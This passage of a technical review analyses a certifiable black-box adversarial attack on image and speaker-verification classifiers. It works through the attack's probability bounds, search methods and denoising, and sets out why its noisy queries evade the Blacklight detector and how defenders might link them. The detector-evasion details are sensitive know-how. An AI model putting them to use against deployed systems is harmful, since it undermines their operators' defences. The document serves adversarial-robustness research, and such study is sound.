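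(1 − α)(1 − 2e^(−2NΔ²))².

The factor 1 − α comes from the randomized query. The squared factor covers the two simulated curves and comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the chance that a curve estimated from N samples is off by more than Δ anywhere. The theorem uses the same N for the simulation and the batch of queries.

With N = 50 and Δ = 0.01, the formula is useless because the term 2e^(−2NΔ²), an upper limit on a probability, is about 1.98, and a limit above 1 carries no information. The expression in brackets is then −0.98, and squaring it gives 96%, which looks like high confidence but is meaningless. With N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives a valid confidence of about 97% (own calculations).

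That 97% only means that both curves are accurate to within five percentage points. To be sure of a success probability of p, the attacker would have to subtract Δ from p_adv before finding the cut-off, and then require a simulated result of at least p + Δ. The published algorithm includes neither margin. With p = 90% and Δ = 0.05, an attacker who used both margins could not move the distribution at all, because even a measured success probability of 100% would only just meet the requirement (own calculation).

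The attacker can address this by simulating more samples. The simulation uses only the noise density, which the attacker chose, so it takes computing time but no queries to the target model, and there is no reason to limit it to 50 or 1,000 samples. About 38,000 noise vectors are enough to estimate a curve to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, and 3.8 million to within a tenth of a point (own calculations). Gaussian noise needs no simulation because it has an exact formula, and the confidence for a single move is then 1 − α. The weakness of Theorem 2 therefore has little effect on the main comparisons, which use Gaussian noise.

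### Would a second noise distribution help?

Defenders have extended this approach by also measuring the same point under a second kind of noise. The standard bound must hold for every classifier with the measured error rate under one kind of noise. The second measurement rules out some of those classifiers, which can only improve the worst case.

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) use a generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma from 1952 to derive a bound from several noise distributions. They also tested whether the single-noise bound is too cautious in practice. They slightly widened the noise around each image for CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise. The probability of the true label rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which cannot happen where the single-noise bound is exact. With enough distributions, the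 new bound can come as close as desired to the classifier's true worst case. In general, however, their proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, and finding the worst-case set becomes a difficult optimization problem.

A more practical version uses two distributions. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) certify larger radii than the standard method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using around 100,000 samples per image. They report that sampling error quickly reduces the theoretical gain.

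The same mathematics applies to wrong labels as well as right ones, so an attacker could in principle use it to justify longer moves. But with batches of 50, sampling error would probably cancel the benefit. The largest theoretical gains also require the model to give the same answer for practically all noise below a certain size. An attacker would therefore need a centre deep inside the region of wrong labels, where the ordinary bound already permits fairly long moves. The condition is least likely to hold near the decision boundary, where the permitted moves are shortest.

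The attacker also has less need for a tighter bound, because a defender must cover every point within a radius and cannot test them all, while an attacker can send a batch to the one destination it is interested in. At a noise scale of 0.025 and a threshold of 10%, adding a second batch of 50 at the same centre raises the longest possible move from 0.060 to 0.070. Sending that batch after the first move instead allows up to another 0.060 (own calculations). A bound based on two kinds of noise would have to nearly double the permitted move to be competitive.

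## Finding a distribution and bringing it close to the original input

The theorem bounds how far the attacker can safely move a certified distribution, but it doesn't show where to find one or which way to move it. Because the permitted moves are short, the attacker needs a starting point already close to the clean image. Hong and colleagues offer two ways to find one.

### Starting from a feature extractor

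The first way uses a second network, which the attacker owns. Before a network labels an image, it converts the image into features, a list of numbers that describe the content. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a change that scrambles them in one network often confuses another. The attacker therefore looks for a change δ to the clean image x that makes this difference as large as possible:

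‖F(x + δ + ε) − F(x + ε)‖.

Here F is the part of the attacker's network that extracts features, and ε is random noise. The formula includes noise because the target model will receive only noisy copies, so a change is useful only if it still has an effect under noise.

The procedure comes from *Certifiable Black-Box Attack* (Hong and Hong, 2023), an earlier version of the paper by two of its authors. The attacker draws some noise, computes which way to change each pixel value to increase the difference, and takes a small step in that direction. The attacker takes up to ten such steps, keeping each value within 3/255 of the clean image, and then tests the result with a randomized query. If it fails, the attacker raises the limit by another 3/255 and tries again, up to 85 times. By then the limit covers the whole brightness range (own calculation).

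The attacker computes the changes on the second network, so only the tests use queries. The first candidate is also very close to the original, with an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.65 on CIFAR-10 (own calculation).

### Starting from static

The second way needs no other network. The attacker draws images of random static until one passes the randomized query, with a limit of 85 attempts. The attacker then runs a binary search along the straight line from that image to the clean one. Each step tests the midpoint between the centre nearest the clean image that is known to pass and the farthest one known to fail. Eight halvings reduce a distance of 20 to less than 0.1 (own calculation). The line may enter and leave the region of wrong labels several times, so the crossing the search finds may not be the one nearest the clean image.

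Starting from static can fail on CIFAR-10 because a network probably gives nearly all static images the same label, which is the correct label for one test image in ten. This would explain why, in one comparison with other attacks, the binary-search version left a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 10.7% accuracy, while it reduced the accuracy of a VGG network, another standard design, to zero. The problem almost disappears on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes.

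### Choosing the direction of each move

Once a distribution has passed, the attacker moves it towards the clean image. If the model mislabelled every noisy copy in the last batch, the attacker moves the centre straight towards that image. Otherwise, the copies that the model still labelled correctly show roughly where the decision boundary is, and the attacker tries to move the centre along the boundary instead of crossing it.

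Hong and Hong turn this into a small optimization problem. Let u be the direction from the current centre to the clean image, and let v₁ to v_k be the directions from the centre to the k correctly labelled copies. The attacker looks for the direction w that maximizes

sin(v₁, w) + … + sin(v_k, w) + cos(u, w).

The cosine is largest when w points at the clean image, and each sine is largest when w is at right angles to the direction of a correctly labelled copy. Moving directly away from such a copy therefore scores as badly as moving directly towards it. The attacker finds w by gradient steps from a random start, without further queries. The guarantee holds for any choice of w because the theorem limits the length of the move in every direction, so a poor choice only wastes queries.

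In high dimensions, this rule changes the direction of movement less than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. On CIFAR-10, a random noise vector is typically within about one degree of a right angle to any fixed direction, so the sines are all close to their maximum whatever w is. If the boundary is flat and 100 of 1,000 copies are correctly labelled, moving straight at the boundary lowers the sines by about 0.05 in total, while the cosine can vary by 1 or more (own calculations). The best direction under the formula is therefore usually close to the straight line to the clean image.

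### How much each part contributes

Hong and colleagues compared three combinations of starting and refinement methods on CIFAR-10 at a noise scale of 0.25 and a threshold of 90%. A random start followed by refinement took 67.5 randomized queries per image on average. Adding the binary search cut this to 10.1, and the feature-based start with refinement took 3.7. All three had certified attack rates near 92%.

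The last figure is doubtful. At the same stated settings, the paper's comparison of noise scales gives 14.4 randomized queries for the feature-based start, and Hong and Hong also reported 14.4 for this combination of parts. If 14.4 is correct, the binary search needs fewer queries. Results at the smaller noise scale of 0.025 don't clearly favour either method. On the VGG network, the feature-based start used 393 model queries, compared with 473 for the binary search, and ended closer to the original, but it left 6.2% of images correctly labelled while the binary search left none. On the ResNet, it used slightly more queries than the binary search.

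The earlier version also shows that refinement adds little after a good start. With the feature-based start, refinement reduced the samples' distance to the clean image from 12.98 to 12.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 87.7 to 87.5 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it also nearly tripled the number of randomized queries, from 5.9 to 17.0.

After a random start, refinement has to cover a much greater distance. With batches of 1,000 at these settings, each move can cover at most about 0.30, so the 72 permitted moves add up to at most about 21 (own calculations). This is enough to bring most CIFAR-10 centres from random noise back to the clean image, but a random centre on ImageNet is at least 112 away. The ImageNet search ran out of moves, with an average of 74 randomized queries and samples still 151 from the original.

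### Why more noise means a closer centre

A sample's distance from the clean image comes from the displacement of the centre and the noise. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d and is almost at right angles to the displacement, so the squared distance is roughly the sum of the two squared lengths. For CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gives a noise length of nearly 14. The measured sample distance was only 12.95, even with the displacement included, because clipping to the valid pixel range shortens the noise.

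The table shows how the balance shifts with the noise scale on CIFAR-10, at a threshold of 90%. The second column was calculated for this report.

| Noise scale | Noise length before clipping | Sample distance | Mean distance | Randomized queries | Certified attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 7.39 | 3.96 | 18.3 | 94.17% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 12.95 | 2.34 | 14.4 | 91.21% |
| 0.50 | 27.7 | 19.41 | 0.43 | 11.4 | 90.00% |

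As the noise grows, the samples move further from the original input while their centre moves closer to it. On ImageNet, the samples' distance from the original rose from 41.8 at a noise scale of 0.10 to 135.5 at 0.50.

The threshold has less effect on distance. Raising it from 50% to 95% at a noise scale of 0.25 increased the CIFAR-10 sample distance only from 12.65 to 13.09. The same change raised the number of randomized queries from 9.3 to 15.9 and lowered the certified attack rate from 97.2% to 90.4%. The kind of noise also made little difference, except for Cauchy noise. On CIFAR-10, it gave a sample distance of 7.82 and a certified attack rate of 94.1%, similar to Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.10.

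### Is it the attack or the noise?

A mean distance of 0.43, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two brightness steps (own calculation). The centre is therefore almost the same as the original picture, and nearly all of the change is noise that anyone could add without a search. The classifier may simply be bad at recognizing very noisy pictures.

The obvious control is to centre the same noise on the clean image and measure the error rate. The published experiments don't include this control at noise scales of 0.10 to 0.50, but other evidence suggests that noise alone causes most of the errors at the upper end of this range.

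Hong and Hong write that in three of their four CIFAR-10 comparisons, most of the certified distributions were centred exactly on the clean input. They present this as a success of the search, since no centre could be closer, but it also means that the model mislabelled at least 90% of noisy copies of those clean images.

The theorem about moves gives a second piece of evidence when applied backwards, from the certified centre to the clean image. At a noise scale of 0.50, a move of 0.43 can lower a 90% success probability to 66% at worst. But 0.43 is an average distance and some centres will be further away, so the bound over all the images is lower. Even with the least favourable spread of distances, plain noise around the clean images must cause errors at least 61% of the time on average (own calculations). At the two smaller noise scales, the centres are too far away relative to the noise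 to give a useful bound.

The certified attack rate at 0.50 is also suspicious. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, a thousand from each class, and the attack certified exactly 90.00% of them. This would happen if the classifier gave almost every very noisy image the same label, because the attack would then certify images from the other nine classes at once and never certify those from the class with that label. Hong and Hong explain the falling rate differently, saying that a small region of wrong labels is easier to find than a large one. Both explanations could be true, but only the first predicts a rate of 90%.

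Work on random noise makes this reading more plausible. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier averaged 40.3% accuracy across five levels of Gaussian noise. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise at scales up to 0.15, and it still classified only 77.5% of test images correctly at 0.15.

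In the comparisons with other attacks, where the noise is smaller, one defence provides something close to a control. It adds noise with a scale of 0.02 to every input, so its accuracy on unattacked images shows the effect of plain noise. On four CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell by at most 5.3 percentage points, and on one it rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the largest fall was 15 points, from 80% to 65%. The certifiable attack, with a noise scale of 0.025, left accuracy at about 11% or less on CIFAR-10 and about 2% or less on CIFAR-100.

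Plain noise therefore can't account for most of the success in those comparisons. The distances on the VGG network support this. The binary-search version had a sample distance of 5.2, whereas noise alone would give only 1.4, so the centre must have moved by about 5.0 (own calculation). A few images may still have passed on noise alone, since the threshold there was only 10%.

### What errors in noise say about nearby errors

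A small displacement doesn't prove that the search contributed nothing, because in high dimensions a small displacement can have a large effect. Ford and colleagues explain why. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and that the model mislabels a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half. The nearest error is then at a distance of

−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is about 0.23. At that noise scale, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. So if one random change in a hundred causes an error, a much smaller change in the right direction will also cause one.

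Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which 1% of noisy copies were mislabelled, then used an attack with full access to the model to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies received a particular wrong label. From that rate, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one with that label at 0.189. An untargeted attack found another error at 0.024. Among these networks, the fit was worst for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted. The formula failed for an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits.

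By the same geometry, if the boundary is flat, a certifiable attack needs a displacement of σ[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(μ)] in the best direction to raise the error rate from μ to the threshold p. At σ = 0.25, going from 1% errors to 90% takes 0.90 (own calculation), which is less than the average of 2.34 on CIFAR-10. Some of the images at that setting may well have needed a real search, but we can't tell how many without the missing control.

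Later work supports the connection between noise and adversarial errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. They found adversarial errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to realistic inputs removed 90% of these errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people would also find the images difficult.

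It makes no difference to an attacker whether the search or the noise fools the model. Ford and colleagues argue that errors on randomly corrupted images already show that a model is insecure. But the distinction matters for judging the method, because if plain noise is enough, the attacker could send one batch of noisy copies of the clean image and certify the result without searching.

### Visibility and the diffusion denoiser

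People can often still recognize an object under strong noise, but they will notice the static. A noise scale of 0.25 typically changes every pixel value by about 64 of 255 brightness steps, compared with about 6 at a scale of 0.025 (own calculations). In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Hong and Hong, HopSkipJumpAttack produced images at an average distance of 0.15 from the originals, while the certifiable attack's samples were 7.39 away even at a noise scale of 0.10. The two attacks took about the same time.

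Hong and colleagues therefore tried removing the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones in many small steps. Such a model normally starts from pure noise, but here the attacker scales the noisy image so that its noise level matches that of an intermediate step, then runs only the remaining steps. At σ = 0.25, the scaling factor is about 0.97 (own calculation).

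As with clipping, the denoiser counts as part of the target model. The guarantee therefore still holds if the attacker denoises the test batch as well as the final samples, but not if they denoise only the final samples, because processing can change error rates drastically. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a noise-trained network classified 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 10% after the pictures were JPEG-compressed.

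The results below are for σ = 0.25 and a threshold of 90%. The ImageNet images were 64 by 64 pixels, so their distances aren't comparable with those for full-size images.

| Images | Denoiser | Sample distance | Mean distance | Randomized queries | Certified attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 12.95 | 2.34 | 14.4 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9.04 | 10.38 | 30.9 | 91.3% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | no | 24.32 | 0.72 | 5.6 | 99.8% |
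| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | yes | 8.48 | 7.30 | 12.9 | 100% |

Denoising reduced the sample distance on ImageNet by almost two thirds but required more than twice as many randomized queries. The changes are still substantial, since a distance of 8.48 spread evenly over an image of this size is about 20 brightness steps per value (own calculation), although a smooth change may be less noticeable than random noise of the same size.

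On average, the centre had to move about four times as far on CIFAR-10 and ten times as far on ImageNet once the denoiser had removed most of the noise. Part of the increase may be because the denoiser also removes some of the attacker's deliberate changes. The attack still certified nearly every image it had certified before, so it can succeed without visible static if the centre moves further.

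### Speaker verification

Hong and colleagues also tested the attack on speaker verification, in which a model decides whether two recordings are of the same person. They attacked a model called ECAPA-TDNN, using 500 pairs from LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading English aloud. Both recordings in each pair came from the same speaker. The features for the starting point came from a different speech model.

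At a threshold of 90%, the attack certified every pair at all three noise scales.

| Noise scale | Sample distance | Mean distance | Randomized queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.35 | 12.67 | 5.4 |
| 0.10 | 26.71 | 12.70 | 3.7 |
| 0.15 | 35.82 | 12.63 | 3.1 |

The mean distance barely changes with the noise, unlike on CIFAR-10. The feature-based start usually passed on the first test, with an average of 1.3 randomized queries, and refinement then shortened the mean distance only from 12.74 to 12.70. A random start ended at 157.5 after about 74 randomized queries, having run out of moves as it did on ImageNet. (The captions for these two comparisons give a noise scale of 0.25, but the distances match the results for 0.10.)

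The test is also easy for the attacker. Both recordings in each pair came from the same speaker, so the attack only had to make the model reject a true match. Loud noise on one recording might do that by itself, and the experiment has no plain-noise control to rule this out. Impersonation, in which one person's recording passes as another's, would be a greater security concern, but these pairs don't test it.

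### White-box and targeted versions

An attacker with full access to the target network could get a better starting point for the same method by computing the feature changes on that network instead of a substitute. Hong and Hong suggest this approach and expect it would raise the certified attack rate significantly.

For the harder, targeted attack, Hong and Hong propose using less noise so that more of the noisy copies fall into the same class. This would also remove most of the advantage that an untargeted attack gets from noise alone. Heavy noise may push a classifier towards one particular label, but an attacker who wants any other label has to move the centre of the distribution.

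## How random queries escape detectors that compare queries

During its search, the certifiable attack sends the model hundreds of noisy images, many of them made by adding random noise to the same central image. Hong and colleagues found that Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with earlier ones, flagged none of them. This is mainly because Blacklight's method of comparing images fails when a small amount of noise is added.

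Chen and colleagues proposed the first such detector in 2019. They trained a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking images. The detector compares these lists rather than pixel values, because a slight shift or rotation changes almost every pixel value and would let an attacker make two similar images seem far apart. If a new query is too close, on average, to its nearest neighbours among the same user's earlier queries, the detector raises an alarm and the user loses the account. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger an alarm.

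*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this design does little against an attacker with many accounts. In tests on CIFAR-10, the detector raised its first alarm after just over 50 queries and then cleared its memory, so it flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The Blacklight detector therefore keeps one record for all users and refuses every flagged query.

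### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture directly with a million others. Blacklight avoids this by reducing each image to a fingerprint of 50 hashes. A hash function turns an input into a random-looking number. The same input always gives the same number, but the slightest change gives an unrelated one. Blacklight makes and compares the fingerprints in four steps:

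1. It rounds every value, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, to steps of 50, which removes most very small changes.
2. It writes the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 of these overlapping windows.
3. It hashes each window together with a secret random number, sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50. An attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't predict which windows these will be.
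4. It compares the 50 hashes with every stored fingerprint and flags the query if it shares more than 25 with any one of them.

With these settings, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Li and colleagues ran five ordinary attacks on each of four image collections, and Blacklight detected every attack. It usually needed no more than seven queries, although the average for the Boundary Attack was as high as 48. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

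### How much noise changes a fingerprint

A window's hash is the same in two images only if all 20 of its values round the same way in both. Hong and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.025 against Blacklight, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 6.4 brightness steps. Two noisy copies of the same value then differ by 7.2 steps on average. Since the rounding boundaries are 50 steps apart, the two copies round differently with a probability of about 7.2/50, or 14.4%. All 20 values in a window round the same way with a probability of 0.856 to the power of 20, or about 4%. Only about two of the 50 hashes in a fingerprint would therefore match, far below the 26 needed for an alarm (own calculations).

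The table repeats the estimate for other noise scales (own calculations).

| Noise scale | Values that round differently | 20-value windows that survive | Matches out of 50 | Matches out of 50 with 50-value windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3% | 56% | 28 | 12 |
| 0.010 | 6% | 31% | 15 | 3 |
| 0.025 | 14% | 4% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.050 | 29% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Half the hashes match at a noise scale of about 0.006 for windows of 20 values and about 0.0024 for windows of 50, the latter being less than one brightness step. Longer windows give the noise more chances to change a hash. Blacklight uses longer windows for ImageNet pictures than for CIFAR-10 pictures, so ImageNet pictures are easier to disguise.

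This estimate assumes that the values in a window are spread evenly and independently between the rounding boundaries. In real images, neighbouring values are often similar. In a smooth patch of sky, for example, they may all be far enough from a boundary that the whole window survives. If all 20 values in every window were equal, about 43% of windows would survive noise of 0.025, giving about 22 matches, and the break-even noise would rise to 0.022 (own calculations). Real images lie between these two cases, so the attack's safety margin may be much smaller than the table suggests.

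Dark areas are especially stable because noise can't push a black pixel below zero and, at this scale, almost never lifts one past the first boundary. A uniform area may matter little, because all its windows have the same hash. Attacks on a dark picture with a few distinct shapes are more likely to be detected, since the picture can have many different windows made up almost entirely of stable values. If about 48% of the windows were stable and the rest behaved as in the table, an alarm would become likely (own calculation). Li and colleagues used windows of 50 values for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, because they had to allow for its dark areas. Hong and colleagues tested Blacklight only on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which contain mostly ordinary photographs.

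### Why the same noise ruins an ordinary attack

Li and colleagues had already tested whether adding noise to queries would hide an attack from Blacklight, and found that it didn't help. They added Gaussian noise to every query of five ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, at six scales from 0.0001 to 0.05, and ran each combination 20 times. At 0.05 every run failed. At the lower scales some runs succeeded, including 45% of the Boundary Attack's runs at 0.01, but Blacklight detected every successful run.

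These results are consistent with the estimate above, because Blacklight counts an attack as detected if it flags even one query. At a noise scale of 0.01, two copies of an image have 15 matching hashes on average, but about one pair in 800 would have more than 25. An attack that sends 1,000 nearly identical images creates about 500,000 pairs, so an alarm is practically certain. At 0.025, the chance that a pair has more than 25 matches is far below one in a billion (own calculations). Li and colleagues didn't test any scale between 0.01 and 0.05, the range in which the certifiable attack operates.

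Ordinary attacks can't use that much noise because many of them rely on single answers. The Boundary Attack, for example, keeps or discards each small step according to one label. Noise of 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8 in ℓ2 distance (own calculation), so the label depends more on the noise than on the step. The NES attack averages over many queries, but it relies on tiny differences between nearby images, and the extra noise hides them.

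Randomized queries avoid this problem because the attacker uses only the share of wrong answers in the batch and already wants a centre that works under noise.

### Detection results

On ImageNet, Hong and colleagues attacked a ResNet that classified 67.9% of clean images correctly. They compared the two versions of their attack with 24 versions of 16 other attacks. Blacklight detected the other attacks on at least 99.9% of images. The table shows a selection.

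| Attack | Detected | Accuracy after attack | Queries | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (uses scores) | 100% | 0.0% | 14 | 25.5 |
| GeoDA | 100% | 3.9% | 181 | 19.1 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100% | 11.4% | 255 | 22.2 |
| PointWise | 100% | 0.0% | 920 | 13.5 |
| SparseEvo | 100% | 0.0% | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| Certifiable attack, feature-based start | 0% | 1.4% | 148 | 13.7 |
| Certifiable attack, binary search | 0% | 0.0% | 603 | 33.1 |

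The accuracy figures for the other attacks don't show how well they would work if Blacklight refused their queries. The Square Attack reduced accuracy to zero even though Blacklight usually caught it after two queries, so the model must have kept answering after detection. With refusals, most of these attacks would probably have failed, as they did for Li and colleagues. But without a detector, the certifiable attack has no clear advantage. The Square Attack needs far fewer queries if scores are available, and SparseEvo, which uses only labels, gets much closer to the original image.

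Blacklight also detected none of the certifiable attack's queries on the smaller images. The attack reduced accuracy to 2.1% or less on four CIFAR-100 networks. On CIFAR-10, the feature-based version reduced accuracy to between 6% and 8%. The binary search version reduced it to zero on two networks and to 10.7% on the other two, where starting from static probably failed for some images.

One set of these results is probably a copy of another, and therefore unreliable. The figures for the certifiable attack are identical in every column for ResNet and ResNeXt, two different CIFAR-10 networks: 8.3% accuracy, 437 queries and a distance of 3.95 for one version of the attack, and 10.7%, 421 and 4.09 for the other. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree so exactly, and the figures for nearly all the other attacks differ between the two networks.

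The copied figures probably belong to ResNet. In a separate test with a defence that adds noise to the inputs, the feature-based attack needed 406 queries on ResNet and ended at a distance of 3.80, close to the copied figures. On ResNeXt it needed 259 queries and ended at 2.77. If the copied figures are ResNet's, the true ResNeXt results against Blacklight are missing, and the zero detection rate is based on eight networks instead of nine, which hardly weakens it.

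Blacklight flagged practically every query that SparseEvo sent, and the undetected runs seem to have sent almost none (own calculation). Hong and colleagues describe SparseEvo as the most resilient of the other attacks because Blacklight detected it on only 86.5% of images for one CIFAR-100 network. However, SparseEvo normally uses its full allowance of 10,000 queries, and on this network it averaged 8,647, almost exactly 86.5% of that. The same relation holds on all eight smaller-image networks.

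### Blacklight had already been beaten

None of the 16 other attacks in this comparison is designed to evade a detector. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues modified ordinary attacks to do so in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), a year before the certifiable attack appeared at the same conference. Their method, OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), uses the detector's refusals as information.

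An OARS attacker first runs a binary search with test queries to find the smallest amount of noise at which the detector rarely refuses them. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack, enlarging its random samples and steps to match. If the detector refuses a query, the attacker draws another. OARS enlarges the variations that the attack already uses to learn about the model, whereas Li and colleagues tested adding noise on top of an unchanged attack.

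Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, OARS raised their success rates from zero to between 81% and 99%. On ImageNet, a modified NES attack, which uses the model's scores, succeeded every time with an average of about 10,600 queries. SurFree, which uses only labels, succeeded on 93% of images with an average of about 1,000 queries. Other label-only attacks succeeded on 38% to 50% of images.

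Making Blacklight stricter helped only a little. When Feng and colleagues lowered the fraction of hashes that must match to raise an alarm from about half to 30%, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. A stricter setting should help even less against the certifiable attack, because two of its noisy copies may share only about two hashes, as many as unrelated photographs can share by chance.

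The certifiable attack has two advantages over OARS. It doesn't need to provoke refusals to find a suitable noise level, and so far it has evaded Blacklight completely. But unlike OARS, it doesn't keep the final image within a fixed distance of the original.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an even simpler way to evade Blacklight. The method divides the image's values into stretches as long as one Blacklight window and changes one random value in each by a full rounding step of 50, which changes almost every hash. On CIFAR-10, this mask of changes has an ℓ2 length of about 2.4, compared with 1.4 for Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.025 (own calculation). A modified Boundary Attack that used a new mask for each query evaded Blacklight and still found an adversarial example.

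### Could a detector link the noisy copies?

Blacklight fails because its fingerprints stop matching, but the images are still very similar. At a noise scale of 0.025, two noisy copies of the same CIFAR-10 image are only about 2.0 apart in ℓ2 distance, while two unrelated images are typically about 20 apart, assuming pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 (own calculations). A detector that measured the distance between images should therefore be able to link the 50 images of a randomized query, although some unrelated photographs are closer than average and could cause false alarms.

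Once a defender has linked the noisy images from an attack, it can estimate their centre by averaging them, which cancels most of the noise. On CIFAR-10, averaging 50 copies gives the centre to within about 0.2, compared with an error of 1.4 for a single copy (own calculations). The defender doesn't need to know the noise distribution for this, only that the noise averages out to zero. Clipping shifts the average slightly for very dark and very bright pixels, but not enough to hide the centre. Hong and colleagues doubt that a defender could adapt Blacklight to their attack. They argue that the defender would need to know the noise distribution and that, even then, the randomness of the samples would make the centre hard to estimate, but the second point is wrong once the defender has linked the images.

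A defender could often link successive batches too. With the feature-based start, the first candidates differ by small steps, and in the refinement stage the centre moves by at most 0.060 at a time. Copies from neighbouring batches are therefore about as close together as copies from the same batch. The binary search makes much larger jumps at first, so its early batches would be harder to link, but the copies within each batch would still be close together.

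Comparing whole images is slow, which is why Li and colleagues introduced hashes. A detector might instead shrink the images before hashing them. Averaging each 8-by-8 block of an ImageNet picture would reduce the noise from 6.4 brightness steps to 0.8. With windows of 20 values on the reduced image, about 35 of 50 hashes should match, enough to trigger an alarm (own calculation). Unrelated pictures with similar layouts would also match more often, so the threshold would need new tests.

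The detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 might also do better than Blacklight, if its network gives similar lists of numbers to an image and its noisy copies. It compares each query with the 50 nearest earlier ones, so one randomized query would supply just enough copies for the next image to trigger an alarm. But it watches each account separately, so an attacker could avoid the alarm by changing accounts after every batch. This would take about three accounts for the 148 queries of the feature-based attack on ImageNet, and 13 for the 603 queries of the binary search (own calculations). Feng and colleagues found that ordinary attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts to get past the same detector. Hong and colleagues tested their attack against only one query-similarity detector, Blacklight.

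If the detector uses ℓ2 distance, the attacker could respond by shifting or rotating each noisy copy slightly at random, which exploits the weakness that Chen and colleagues pointed out. As with denoising, the certificate would still hold if the attacker processed the final samples in the same way, but the attacker would need a centre that still works after this processing.

An attacker could also wait for the detector to clear its records. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's records every day or so, and calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest ordinary attack. The images in a randomized query don't depend on the model's answers to one another, so the attacker could send one a day. At that rate, the 148 queries of the feature-based attack on ImageNet would take about five months (own calculation), even against a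 detector that could link every copy.

### A detector that watches the scores

The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in June 2026 uses both image similarity and the model's scores. Its first phase resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80, and adds secret randomness to the rounding. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn how much noise is enough to evade detection. Once the detector has collected at least 15 similar queries, the second phase uses the model's scores for them, which the owner can see even if users receive only labels.

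The second phase looks for a pattern over time. In an ordinary attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift. With similar but harmless queries, such as still pictures from a security camera, the score should vary without a trend. The detector applies the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and raises an alarm if they do. On ImageNet, the detector had an average true-positive rate of 100% across five ordinary attacks and a false-positive rate of 6%. Blacklight's true-positive rate was 91%, and its false-positive rate was 42%, mainly because it flagged the camera pictures.

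Lee and colleagues also compared their first phase with OARS. Two OARS attacks failed on all 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet images but on none from CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks on CIFAR-10. The query limit can't explain this difference, since the successful attacks in the earlier study took only a few thousand queries on average.

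The noise levels in this test give a rough idea of whether the certifiable attack would evade the same detectors. To get past Blacklight, the OARS version of the Boundary Attack set its noise to a standard deviation of 4.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, presumably in brightness steps. For the new detector, it used between 8 and 9. The certifiable attack's 6.4 steps lie between these levels, which suggests they are enough for Blacklight but might not be enough for the new detector's first phase. An attacker could raise the noise scale to 0.04, or about 10 steps, which would increase the length of the noise on CIFAR-10 from 1.4 to 2.2 (own calculations).

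Lee and colleagues discuss the certifiable attack but don't test it. They expect existing detectors to flag it because it repeatedly queries the model with similar inputs, but this contradicts Hong and colleagues' result with Blacklight. The second phase of Lee and colleagues' own detector may help the attack. They deliberately included noisy copies of a single image among the harmless sequences, and their detector flagged none of the 200 they tried. A randomized query is also a set of noisy copies of a single image, so its scores should show no pattern over time either.

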